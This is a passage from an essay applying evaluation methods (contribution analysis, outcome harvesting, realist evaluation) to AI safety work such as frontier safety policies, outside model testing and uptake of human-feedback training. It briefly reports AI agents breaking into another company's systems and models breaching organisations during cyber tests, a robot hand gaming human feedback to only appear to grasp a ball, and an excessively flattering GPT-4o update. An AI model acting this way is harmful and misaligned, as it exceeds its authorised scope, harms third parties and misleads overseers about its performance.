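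This changes what counts as a rival explanation. Government pressure and evaluation research could easily have belonged to the same package, even though they look like competing explanations. Pressure is a rival only if it would have produced the same policies without the research.

**Existing evidence.** The best evidence for step 3 is in Anthropic's first policy, where the company thanked ARC Evals for its expertise, particularly on testing models for autonomy, and credited it with originating the framework that inspired Anthropic's approach. The public evidence for OpenAI is weaker. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, and OpenAI described the test when it released the model, but that was nine months before it published its policy. Google DeepMind had its own researchers, including Shevlane, working on such evaluations, so research probably influenced its policy whether or not ARC Evals did.

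**Rivals and weak links.** In step 4, the evaluator can discard some rival explanations on timing alone. Delahais and Toulemonde rule out any cause that came after its supposed effect, and the Seoul commitments came after Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. The test is less decisive for Google DeepMind, which published its framework four days before the summit and may well have written it with the summit in mind. Expected laws can influence policies in the same way.

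Government pressure in general began earlier, so timing can't rule it out as an explanation. But the White House commitments come close to providing the missing comparison. The companies were under pressure in July 2023 and produced promises without thresholds, which suggests that pressure alone was not enough. This evidence is only moderately strong, because seven companies negotiating a common text with a government will commit to less than one company writing its own policy.

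Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, so it had no rival's policy to match. Competition could still explain that policy if Anthropic wanted to look safer than other companies, and it explains the later policies rather well.

The most serious rival explanation is that staff inside the companies would have produced much the same policies without ARC Evals. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, and people at all three companies helped write the May paper. If so, the claim that ARC Evals contributed to the policies is weaker, but the claim that research on evaluations contributed is not, because the same staff had done some of that research. A funder of outside researchers and a historian of the field could therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

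An evidence table for the case might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Bearing on the claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research helped shape Anthropic's policy | Credit to ARC Evals in the policy | Confirms | Medium |
| Outside research helped shape OpenAI's policy | ARC Evals' earlier test of GPT-4 | Confirms | Weak |
| Government pressure was enough by itself | No thresholds in the White House commitments | Refutes | Medium |
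| The Seoul commitments caused the 2023 policies | Both policies came out months earlier | Refutes | Strong |
| Company staff could have managed without outsiders | Staff co-wrote the May 2023 paper | Confirms | Medium |

Step 5, gathering more evidence, should concentrate on the last row. An evaluator would interview the people who wrote the policies and ask for dated drafts, to see whether thresholds appeared before or after discussions with ARC Evals. Hopkins, in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, warns that some decision-makers avoid crediting outside influence. Anthropic did credit it, but that isn't conclusive either, because praising an independent group is easy and makes a company's policy look less self-serving. i2Insights' *Assessing research contribution claims* recommends asking a few well-placed people with no vested interest what would have happened otherwise.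 Such people may be hard to find in a field this small. Former employees probably come closest, though some have grievances.

On the public evidence, the revised story in step 6 would differ by company. Research on dangerous-capability evaluations probably contributed to Anthropic's policy, and ARC Evals probably contributed to its form. Research probably contributed to the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind too, but it is unclear how much outsiders contributed. For companies that first published a policy after the Seoul summit, a promise to governments was the more immediate cause, and the research mattered mainly because it had shaped that promise. California law is now enough to make large developers publish a framework, so the original package is no longer necessary there.

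### When companies loosen their policies

The contribution story changes again if the outcome is a policy that constrains the company that wrote it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The new version also dropped the requirement to safety-test some fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's list of changes omitted the change to testing.

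In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for its fourth level of danger before training a model at the third. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this promise. Its page of past policy versions did not highlight the change, although it linked to a marked-up copy that showed it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

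The policies did have some effect before these changes. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the third level. But the causes that led companies to adopt policies were evidently not enough to make them keep the most demanding promises. Competition may have helped the policies spread when publishing one was easy, but it seems to have weakened them once following one might mean falling behind competitors. Better tests would not have fixed this, since the companies' difficulty was not a lack of capability.

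An evaluation that ended in 2024, or a funder who only counted published policies, would have reported a success and missed all this. Ton describes the same mistake in a Dutch program that paid charities for advocacy. Most of the charities relied heavily on counts of laws changed and publications issued, although an official in the government's evaluation office would have preferred to learn how their strategies had worked and changed. The California law makes quiet revision harder by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but a company can still weaken its framework openly.

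### How much did the research contribute?

A funder will want to know how much of the credit belongs to the research. BetterEvaluation lists this as a question contribution analysis is not suited to answer. The method is unsuited because the research is only one part of a causal package. If research and government pressure were both necessary, removing either would have prevented the policy. Each would then get 100 percent of the credit, for a total of 200 percent. Nothing in the evidence supports splitting the credit evenly, even though that would bring the total to 100 percent.

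Ton, Mayne and colleagues accept that the size of one cause's contribution cannot be estimated when causes work only in combination. In other cases, they think evaluators can offer a ranking or a plausible range. In their example, evaluators of a business support program in Ethiopia compared firms that received support with firms that did not. They also asked firms how much their results had changed and how much the program had influenced the change, and combined the answers into "contribution scores". A statistical analysis of the scores gave a second estimate of the program's effect on profits, which helped narrow the range from the comparison. The evaluators then fed low and high estimates into a model of the national economy to get a range for jobs created.

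Contribution scores would be less useful for safety policies. Twelve companies are too few to analyze this way, and the people giving the scores would be judging their own influence or their employer's independence. The evaluators in Ethiopia could check self-reports against firms outside the program, but no leading AI developer could serve as a similar comparison, because all of them have been exposed to the same research and politics. It is more realistic to ask the people who wrote each policy, separately, to rank the influences on it. An evaluator could then give more weight to answers that go against the speaker's interest.

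Even a perfect ranking of causes would not be enough for a funder to decide where the next grant should go. Research may have been the most important cause of the first policies, but more of it may add little if companies now have adequate tests and lack reasons to act on the results.

### The objection that the method lacks rigor

Vaessen and Raimondo applied contribution analysis to prizes awarded by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. They concluded in 2012 that the method had not matured into a rigorous way to evaluate impact and needed firmer grounds for its causal claims. Itad (2019), a British evaluation consultancy, reports two later, more specific criticisms. Schmitt and Beach object that evaluators treat causal processes as assumptions, which they often never test. Befani and Stedman-Bryce complain that the method gives too little guidance on collecting data.

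Defenders reply that the steps are at least open to inspection. Delahais and Toulemonde argue that a structured, traceable procedure can make theory-based evaluation more rigorous, but they admit it takes so much time and skill that they can promise a rigorous analysis of only a few causal questions. Other evaluators have added process tracing and Bayesian updating to assess how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. These additions answer much of the complaint about guidance, but they come from other methods, so the complaint still applies to an evaluation that follows only the six steps.

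A further weakness is how evaluators revise their claims. Delahais writes that they progressively flesh out contribution claims rather than validating or discarding them, so that "the project contributes" may become "the project contributes when x and y are present, unless z occurs". This is sensible if the evaluator then looks for new cases with x and y. Without new cases, the added conditions can protect the claim from any evidence against it. For example, an evaluator might decide that research leads to binding safety policies "unless competition is intense". That claim fits everything that has happened so far and would be hard to test.

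Nielsen and Lemire were still proposing tentative quality standards in 2026, so the field had not yet agreed on how to tell a good contribution analysis from a poor one. Funders could start by having two teams work separately from the same documents and interviews about the safety policies, then checking whether their accounts agree.

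## Outcome harvesting, tested on outside scrutiny of AI models

Contribution analysis requires a known result to explain, which was available for frontier safety policies. Funders often don't know what their grants have changed, and outcome harvesting is a method for finding out. The evaluator collects changes that have already happened, whether or not anyone planned them, and works back from each one to determine whether the project helped cause it.

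Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an independent evaluator, began developing outcome harvesting with colleagues in the early 2000s. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012) defines an outcome as an observable change in what a person, group or institution does, including its policies and its relationships with others. A regulator's decision to start asking developers about deception is an outcome in this sense, but a new paper on deceptive models is not. A change of attitude counts only if it shows in behavior. Persuading someone not to act can also count, so a harvest could include a developer's decision to withhold a model after outside testers objected. Wilson-Grau and Britt admit that outcomes in which someone doesn't act are awkward to write down.

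In *Three Questions to Support Dealing with Complexity Under Real World Constraints*, Wilson-Grau recommends outcome harvesting when people disagree about the problem or the solution, or can't foresee the results. One of his clients wanted to promote peace across a region but found no established way to do it. Its staff planned only 12 months ahead, and every six months they looked at which changes they had influenced instead of measuring progress against indicators chosen at the start. Alignment researchers working on a problem that nobody had described three years ago are in a similar position.

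### From the change back to its causes

Wilson-Grau and Britt call the person or organization whose influence they are studying the change agent. Their method has six steps:

1. Agree with the people who will use the findings on the questions to answer and the detail each outcome needs.
2. Read reports, press releases and other records, and draft a description of each change and of the change agent's part in it.
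3. Go through the drafts with the change agent, who corrects them and adds outcomes that the records missed.
4. Ask independent people who know about an outcome whether the description is right. This is called substantiation.
5. Sort the outcomes, for example by year or objective, and look for patterns.
6. Help the users discuss what to do about the findings.

Step 3 usually takes several rounds. In one harvest, a women's rights organization's report on funding had apparently inspired a new fund in the United States. The first draft gave little more than the fund's existence. The harvester asked who had created it, when and where, and whether the organization had done anything more active than publishing the report to bring it about. Researchers should expect that last question too, because people can easily assume that a paper influenced a decision when the two merely share a subject.

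Substantiation provides much of the method's rigor. *Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool* (Carmen Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide, reserves the word for checks with outside witnesses. Documents can confirm that a change took place, but they often contain little about who contributed to it, so someone has to ask a witness. The guide recommends contacting two or three witnesses per outcome, since only one or two may reply. It also advises evaluators to decide beforehand what they will do if a witness contradicts the change agent. When the purpose is to judge a project, its staff should not rewrite the outcome statement afterwards.

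### Usable and vague statements

"Outside testing has made AI companies take safety more seriously" is too vague an outcome statement for a witness to confirm or deny. It omits the companies' names, the date and anything they now do differently. A usable version would be: "In the second half of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let the American and British AI safety institutes test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before releasing them."

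The description of the contribution also needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "METR shaped the debate on testing" is too vague. A better description is "In early 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, which showed both companies that outsiders could do such work." The tests are on record, and someone who worked at either company could say whether they changed anyone's mind.

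The more exact statement covers much less. It leaves out Google DeepMind, and it doesn't establish that either company took the results seriously. An evaluator who wants to include either claim has to write a separate statement for it and find someone to confirm it.

### Oxfam Novib's harvest

Oxfam Novib, a Dutch development charity, used the method to evaluate a five-year, €22 million program on livelihoods and political participation. It wanted to know what its 38 grantees had achieved, whether they had influenced policy and practice, and how the program had helped. The evaluators, including Wilson-Grau, corresponded with each grantee, usually for two or three rounds, until both sides agreed on what had changed and what part the grantee had played. The harvest produced nearly 200 outcomes from 30 grantees and a 400-page report.

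Causal Map's *Outcome harvesting* (2026), a working paper that reviews three published harvests, gives the results of the checking. The evaluators tried to substantiate every other outcome, 112 in all, which suggests a total slightly above 200. They got answers on 66:

| Result | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Fully confirmed | 30 |
| Partly confirmed | 21 |
| Mixed answers | 12 |
| Disagreement | 3 |
| No witness reached | 46 |

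Witnesses disagreed in only three cases but did not answer in 46, so the rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 3 percent, if all the missing witnesses would have agreed, to about 44 percent, if they would all have disagreed. Neither extreme is likely, and people can fail to answer for many reasons.

The larger problem is that grantees nominated the witnesses. Causal Map points out that few disagreements could mean either that the descriptions were accurate or that this kind of check rarely overturns a description. To tell which, one would need to know how often witnesses chosen by someone else disagree, and the harvest does not include that figure.

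Evaluators did better in a later program funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, whose staff had recorded 1,700 outcome statements. According to Wilson-Grau and colleagues, independent evaluators chose a sample, concentrating on outcomes where the program claimed high significance and a big contribution, and picked the witnesses themselves. They also used contribution analysis and judged whether the program's part had been necessary and whether it had been sufficient. In a Cambodian harvest, the evaluators picked witnesses at random from names supplied by the partner organizations. Those organizations had an interest in the findings, and random selection could not remove any bias in their list.

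Oxfam Novib ended up with a partly checked catalogue of changes. The evaluators warned readers to be careful about comparing numbers of outcomes, because each grantee had reported what it considered its ten most significant ones. The evaluators budgeted 11.5 hours per grantee for the catalogue, and some grantees spent two to four times as long on it as the evaluators did.

### Securing Water for Food and the words "directly due"

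The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran Securing Water for Food with Swedish, Dutch and South African partners. The program backed inventions to help farmers grow more food with less water. Its funders suggested outcome harvesting for the final evaluation. Dexis, which did the evaluation, later presented it as a successful example of the method.

For *Final Performance Evaluation of Securing Water for Food Grand Challenge for Development*, Hemson, Caplan and colleagues (2018) visited 17 of the 40 funded projects, conducted 39 interviews, and surveyed 221 farmers and other users at 14 projects. Many of their questions came from the funders' list of expected results, such as whether the projects had made water more accessible. This is a reasonable way to check targets, but outcome harvesting is supposed to start with whatever has changed, expected or not.

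Hemson and colleagues state in their summary that 90 percent of beneficiaries had better access to water, and 95 percent had better water efficiency, "directly due to SWFF's innovations". Wilson-Grau and Britt list such claims of attribution among the common mistakes in outcome harvesting. In their section on impact, Hemson and colleagues explain that strict attribution was not possible because they lacked clear baselines and a robust counterfactual.

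The 90 percent figure is also weaker than it looks, because it averages the shares from four projects (100, 90, 68 and 100 percent) without weighting them by the number of respondents. Across the four projects, 43 people said their access to water had improved. The shares imply that 51 people answered, which puts the overall share at 84 percent. Elsewhere, the evaluation counts 23 users of a South African forecasting service as having benefited, although the service had not started and, according to a footnote, they only expected to benefit.

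The updated *Final Performance Evaluation* (Hemson, Caplan and colleagues, 2020) repeated the claim but added that women and the poor had benefited less. The evidence supports a more modest claim. Most of the users who answered said that they had benefited and credited the inventions, and most of the inventors said that the program had been decisive for them at some stage, though they had received its money. An outcome harvest would also have described specific changes, such as farmers in a named district planting a second crop, and asked someone outside the program about them.

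### The European AI & Society Fund's grantees

Philanthropic funders of AI policy work have so far relied heavily on reports from grantees. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) draws on reports written in April 2023 by 16 organizations, many of which had worked on the European Union's AI Act. Fund staff summarized the reports that October and arranged them under the Fund's own objectives and indicators.

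This is self-report, but some of its claims would make good material for a harvest because they identify an institution and something it did. For example, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, and the Fund credits campaigns by the digital rights groups Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi). The Fund adds that one of the two members of parliament leading work on the Act had publicly recognized the campaigns' role, which is close to substantiation. Other claims depend entirely on the people making them. EDRi said of the civil society coalition, which it helped to coordinate, that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". An evaluator would want to check that claim with someone who had voted against the coalition's position.

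The Parliament's vote also settled only its negotiating position. The final Act of 2024 lets police use real-time biometric identification in listed circumstances. It bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, although the Parliament had also wanted to ban it in policing and border control. The Fund made clear that negotiations were continuing, but a funder who filed the report in 2023 and never returned to it would overestimate what the campaigns won.

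Self-reporting has the advantage of taking little time. One grantee told the Fund that light reporting left more time for useful work, and a harvest like Oxfam Novib's would have used much of that time. A sensible compromise might be to keep the short reports and have an outsider check two or three of the largest claims each year.

### A small harvest on outside scrutiny

Suppose a foundation that supports independent testers such as METR wants to know what has changed in outside scrutiny of frontier models, and whether its grantees helped. Three outcomes might look like this:

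| | Embedded evaluators | Testing before release | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI | The Illinois legislature |
| What they did | Promised to take in outside evaluators | Let two government institutes test new models before release | Adopted a law on outside audits of frontier developers |
| When | September 2026 | Second half of 2024 | 2025–26 session |
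| Evidence | Public statements by the chief executives | Joint reports by the institutes | The bill's text and the recorded votes |
| Possible contributors | Independent testers, security incidents, fear of regulation | ARC Evals' tests in 2023, government pressure, company staff | Earlier bills in other states, advocacy groups, developers |
| Who could confirm | Former company staff, officials who dealt with both companies | People who arranged access on each side | Legislative staff, lobbyists for and against |

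**Embedded evaluators.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026 and committed his company to hosting third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Public promises count as outcomes in outcome harvesting. BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open textbooks, includes a minister's declaration about government contracts among its examples. The two companies' promises therefore qualify as outcomes, but they aren't enough to establish a norm across the field.

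On September 29, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that covers an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This suggests the idea of outside scrutiny was spreading, although an auditor might visit only once a year, while an embedded evaluator would presumably be there most of the time. If outside staff actually arrive, the person harvesting outcomes should record that as a separate outcome, with details of what the staff are allowed to see and publish.

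METR can plausibly claim to have contributed to the pledges, because in August it published an independent investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack itself is an obvious rival explanation, since companies whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers have reason to invite outside scrutiny regardless of what outsiders have published. METR's own account of its contribution would also be weak evidence, because it could gain work and influence from the pledges.

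The institutes' reports leave little doubt that the models were tested before release. It is harder to tell what the companies did with the results, or whether they would have released the same models without the tests.

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for some tests, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. A harvest that recorded only whether outsiders tested each model would have missed this reduction in testing time.

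Testing can also do harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On August 31, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations. Less than two weeks later it promised to take in embedded evaluators. A grantee would be tempted to leave the halt out of its annual report and include only the promise. The foundation needs both, because the halt suggests that a badly contained test can set back the practice it was meant to establish.

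**Illinois SB 315.** Law is the easiest of the three to document because the legislature publishes its votes and each version of a bill. A finished statement would therefore give the date of the final vote. The governor's signature and a developer's first completed audit would be further outcomes because different actors are responsible for them, and only the audit would show that a developer had changed its behavior.

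Contribution is harder to establish. An evaluator could compare the audit clause in successive drafts with language that advocacy groups had proposed. A close match would be good evidence that somebody had used the groups' work, unless both had copied an older bill. That bill could be California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California's 2025 law requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but not to hire any. The harvest should also include the veto. Few people who campaigned for SB 1047 would volunteer the veto as an outcome of their work, so a lobbyist who opposed the bill might be the best person to ask.

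### Missing outcomes and missing sizes

Wilson-Grau and Britt know that people under-report failures. They tell harvesters to ask directly for negative outcomes and to warn change agents that an all-positive list will look either implausible or too cautious. The warning may help, but a grantee hoping for renewed funding still has a reason to leave failures out.

A harvest also captures only what its informants know about. This is a serious limit in AI, where a developer may quietly fix a fault that an outside tester found and never tell the tester. Asking people inside the companies would help, if confidentiality agreements allow them to answer. Two checks can reveal gaps in a harvest, though neither would find a change that no informant had noticed. In a harvest for ActionAid Denmark, participants reviewed all the outcomes, decided which kinds of change seemed to be missing, and added more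 outcomes the following week. Causal Map proposes a similar check that compares the outcomes with a list of objectives written beforehand, to show which objectives have none.

The number of outcomes is a nearly meaningless measure of the size of an impact. The Fund lists twelve positions that the European Parliament adopted in a single vote on the AI Act. Under the rules, evaluators could record these as either twelve outcomes or one, and a grantee with twelve would look more productive.

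ActionAid Denmark tried to measure the size of contributions by asking change agents to rate their contribution to each outcome as a percentage. Most of the ratings were above 60 percent, and the evaluator lowered some where there was little documentary evidence. Witnesses then rated the contributions to 18 outcomes and gave a lower figure than the change agent for only three, though in one of those the witness said 50 percent and the change agent 90. These ratings measure how important participants thought the change agents had been, not the change agents' shares of the credit.

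For testing before release, the foundation could avoid some of these problems by starting from a list of every model that the leading developers released in a year. For each model, someone would find out whether outsiders had tested it before release, for how long, and whether they were free to publish. This would take a few weeks. It would show which releases no outsider had tested beforehand and what proportion had been tested, a figure that could fall as well as rise. The list would still leave out models that developers use only internally, unless the companies chose to disclose them.

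## Realist evaluation and why some safety research is taken up and some is not

A complete list of model releases would show that outsiders tested some models and not others, but it wouldn't explain why. Realist evaluation is a method for explaining such uneven results. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, two British social scientists, set it out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. They wanted evaluators to ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why, rather than only whether a program works. *What is this thing called a mechanism?*, by Lemire, Kwako and colleagues, calls this question the cornerstone of the method.

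Pawson and Tilley were reacting against controlled experiments, which compare people who received a program with similar people who did not. According to TASO's *Realist evaluation*, a briefing from an English education charity, they thought such comparisons strip out context. Geoff Wong, a lecturer in primary care, similarly warned at the Institute of Medicine workshop on complex programs that an evaluator who controls for context may remove what triggers the effect.

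There are too few leading AI developers to run a controlled experiment. But Pawson and Tilley's question of what works, for whom and in what circumstances suits alignment research well, because developers adopt some of its results quickly and ignore others.

### Context, mechanism and outcome

Realist evaluators write their explanations as context-mechanism-outcome statements. The context is the situation a program enters, and the outcome is the change that follows. The mechanism is how the program produces that change, often by altering people's reasoning or resources.

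*What's in a mechanism?* (Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2015) uses security cameras to show how a mechanism differs from an activity. When cameras reduce crime, it is because potential offenders come to believe they are more likely to be caught. Installing the cameras is the activity, and the offenders' change of mind is the mechanism. In Wong's example, letting go of an object is the intervention, and gravity is the mechanism that makes it fall. Context also matters, since the same object falls more slowly on the Moon.

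Logic models usually leave mechanisms out. Dalkin and colleagues cite Carol Weiss's distinction between implementation theory, which they liken to a logic model, and program theory, which deals with how people respond to what the program does.

This statement about alignment research is faulty: "In a competitive market, the publication of a paper on human feedback led AI developers to adopt the technique." Publication is an activity, and the statement doesn't explain what anyone at a developer concluded from the paper, so one could write the same sentence about any paper that came before any change. Replacing "publication" with "competition" would not help, because the developers were competing before the paper appeared, which makes competition part of the context.

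A realist evaluator might explain the uptake of research on human feedback this way: "A company was selling access to a language model that often ignored instructions. Its managers concluded from the research that human feedback would make the model more useful to customers, so they made it part of standard training." The company's situation is the context, the managers' conclusion is the mechanism, and the new training routine is the outcome. The evaluator could test this explanation by interviewing the managers or reading their planning documents, and might find that they had a different reason.

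Many evaluators fail to separate mechanisms from program components. Renmans (2024) lists this separation among the principles of a genuine realist evaluation, and repeats a warning from Pawson and Manzano-Santaella about "fake handbags", evaluations that are realist only in name.

### A technique that developers adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Researchers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. If it gives the two answers scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

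1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Finally, the researchers train the original model to produce answers that score highly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. People often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do, but they can recognize it when they see it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta had also trained chat models on human feedback.

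### Public benchmarks that developers pass over

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring a model's answers, and researchers often publish one so that anyone can use it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such benchmarks, four working in industry and one in academia. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, interviewed each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, and coded the transcripts to find common themes.

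The participants in industry said they did not use published benchmarks in their safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), logs of user activity, and user feedback. One described these internal evaluations as an ecosystem that constantly adapts. By contrast, only one of the five who had published benchmarks updated his regularly. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to.

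Most of the benchmark builders also had little idea who used their work. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it. He had meant to maintain it, but without hearing of any users he had little reason to. Another participant suspected that companies publicize safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign.

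Five interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and drawn mainly from people they knew. The participants had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so teams that test for catastrophic risks may behave differently. Companies do report scores on some public benchmarks. OpenAI's 2022 paper on human feedback, for example, included results from public tests of truthfulness and bias. The interviews are better evidence of which tests people in industry rely on to make decisions than of which scores companies publish.

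### Two rival explanations

Two context-mechanism-outcome hypotheses could explain why developers took up human feedback but not public benchmarks.

| | Commercial benefit | Ease of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Developers compete for paying customers | Engineers have short deadlines and established tools |
| Mechanism | Managers expect the research to make the product sell better | Engineers expect to use the research without rebuilding their systems |
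| Outcome for human feedback | Developers adopt it because customers prefer the resulting model | Developers adopt it because it adds a stage to training they already do |
| Outcome for benchmarks | Developers neglect them because few customers ask for the scores | Developers neglect them because fixed prompts don't fit their products or test systems |

The evidence so far favors commercial benefit over ease of integration as the explanation for uptake. In 2022, developers adopted human feedback even though they had to hire people to compare answers, train a reward model, and then run a form of training that often went wrong. Participants in industry also described building internal evaluation systems, although downloading a benchmark is much easier.

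A defender of the second hypothesis could reply that a benchmark is easy to run but hard to fit into a decision about a particular product. That may be true, but "ease" then means little more than usefulness, and the hypothesis could explain any outcome. An evaluator should choose a measure of ease beforehand, such as the number of working weeks from downloading a benchmark to getting a first usable result.

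To test whether commercial benefit or ease of integration better explains uptake, an evaluator needs cases where developers differ in one but not the other. Suppose hospitals began to require a minimum score on a public mental health benchmark before buying a chatbot. If the developers that sell to hospitals started using the benchmark to decide on releases, while others with equally suitable software did not, this would favor commercial benefit. Or suppose no customer asked for the score, but somebody added the benchmark to a testing package that half the developers already ran. If only those developers started using it, this would favor ease of integration.

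Something like the second case has happened with human feedback. In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Within months the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that doesn't sell a chatbot, had used it to train a large language model. Meta used the harder method in 2023 and direct preference optimization for its next generation of models in 2024. So commercial benefit may explain why the large companies took up human feedback when it was difficult, and ease of integration may explain why others followed. Pawson and Tilley's question "for whom" can be answered this way, with different reasons for different developers.

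Two pieces of research and a few developers are too few to settle the matter, especially when the evaluator chose them knowing how they turned out. With more cases, the evaluator can use qualitative comparative analysis, which sets out in a truth table the combinations of conditions that go with uptake. The evaluator should also consider explanations outside the table. One participant told Li and colleagues that a benchmark prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, because developers' training data will soon include it. If staff avoid public benchmarks for that reason, more customers or better software would not change their minds.

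### Uptake without a safety gain

A method can be widely adopted without making models safer. Human feedback did bring some improvements. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one public test. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, though it was not significantly less biased.

But training of this kind rewards whatever people approve of. The problem fits the same three-part form. When people judge answers they can't check (context), they approve of those that look right (mechanism), and the training produces a model that is good at giving answers that look right (outcome). In a simple example OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In April 2025 the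 company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

Uptake can also have effects that no test of a single model would reveal. Training with human feedback helped make ChatGPT popular, and critics argue that this intensified competition to build more powerful systems. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's inventors, replied in 2023 that the early work had been valuable, partly because researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. If the commercial hypothesis is right, the critics' worry deserves some weight, because the same quality got the technique adopted and attracted investment. Companies would then be choosing research because it helps sales, and the research they chose could have a large, small or negative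 effect on safety.

Low uptake isn't necessarily a loss either. Internal evaluations that change with users' behavior may find more problems than a benchmark nobody has updated since publication. One participant worried that benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety. She also thought that benchmarks, unlike internal evaluations, could hold developers accountable to a standard they did not set. Outsiders rarely see the internal evaluations, so they can't judge the quality of those tests. Li and colleagues want companies to publish descriptions of their methods, and suggest that a body like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information on which benchmarks developers use. An evaluator would need the same information to test the two hypotheses.

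### Telling context from mechanism

Critics of realist evaluation object that nobody can reliably tell a context from a mechanism. In *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention*, Shaw, Steele Gray and colleagues (2018) describe meeting this problem when they studied community health care in Canada and New Zealand. Evaluators usually treat a government policy as context, but in this study a policy expressed an important mechanism early in the chain of causes that eventually helped patients. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the distinction may be arbitrary, because earlier mechanisms become context when researchers focus on later steps. They still think the approach is worth using if researchers justify where they draw the line.

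Human feedback is a similar case. ChatGPT's success was an outcome of OpenAI's decisions in 2022, and by 2023 it was part of the context for every other developer's decisions.

Pawson and Tilley's changing definitions have added to the confusion about what a mechanism is. *The concept of mechanism from a realist approach* traces these changes. In 1997, they defined a mechanism as a kind of theory about people's choices and capacities. In 2002, Pawson called it the subjects' interpretation of the program, and in 2004 the two added that it is usually hidden and sensitive to context.

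Nielsen and Lemire quote John Mayne, who developed contribution analysis, as writing in a posthumous publication that he had "always found discussions on mechanisms confusing". His complaint, slightly different from Shaw's, was that evaluators usually describe mechanisms in more general terms than the specific links in a program's theory of change. He preferred to work with causal packages. The mechanism "commercial incentives", for example, could describe almost anything a company does. A causal package for human feedback would list the published method, the money to pay people for comparisons, and competition for customers. That list is easier to check, but it leaves out why managers decided as they did.

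Dalkin and colleagues reply to this confusion by splitting the mechanism into the resources that a program introduces and the reasoning that those resources prompt:

M (resources) + C → M (reasoning) = O.

They developed the formula while evaluating end-of-life care at 14 medical practices in England. Doctors and nurses were supposed to put dying patients on a register to plan their care, but they registered fewer patients with other illnesses than with cancer. The evaluators could not decide whether the context was the illnesses, the care homes where many of these patients lived, or the register itself. Using the formula, they classified the register as the resource, the unpredictable course of the other illnesses as the context, the staff's anxiety about registering someone who might recover as the reasoning, and the low number of registrations as the outcome.

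The formula gives evaluators a practical way to classify each factor. Anything the program introduced is a resource, anything already there is context, and anybody's response is reasoning. For human feedback at OpenAI, the resource was the published method, the context was a model that ignored instructions, and the reasoning was managers' expectation that customers would prefer a better model. The formula doesn't fully answer Shaw and colleagues, because ChatGPT's success is an outcome when the evaluator studies OpenAI but becomes context when the evaluator studies Google. This isn't a problem if each statement names one developer and one date.

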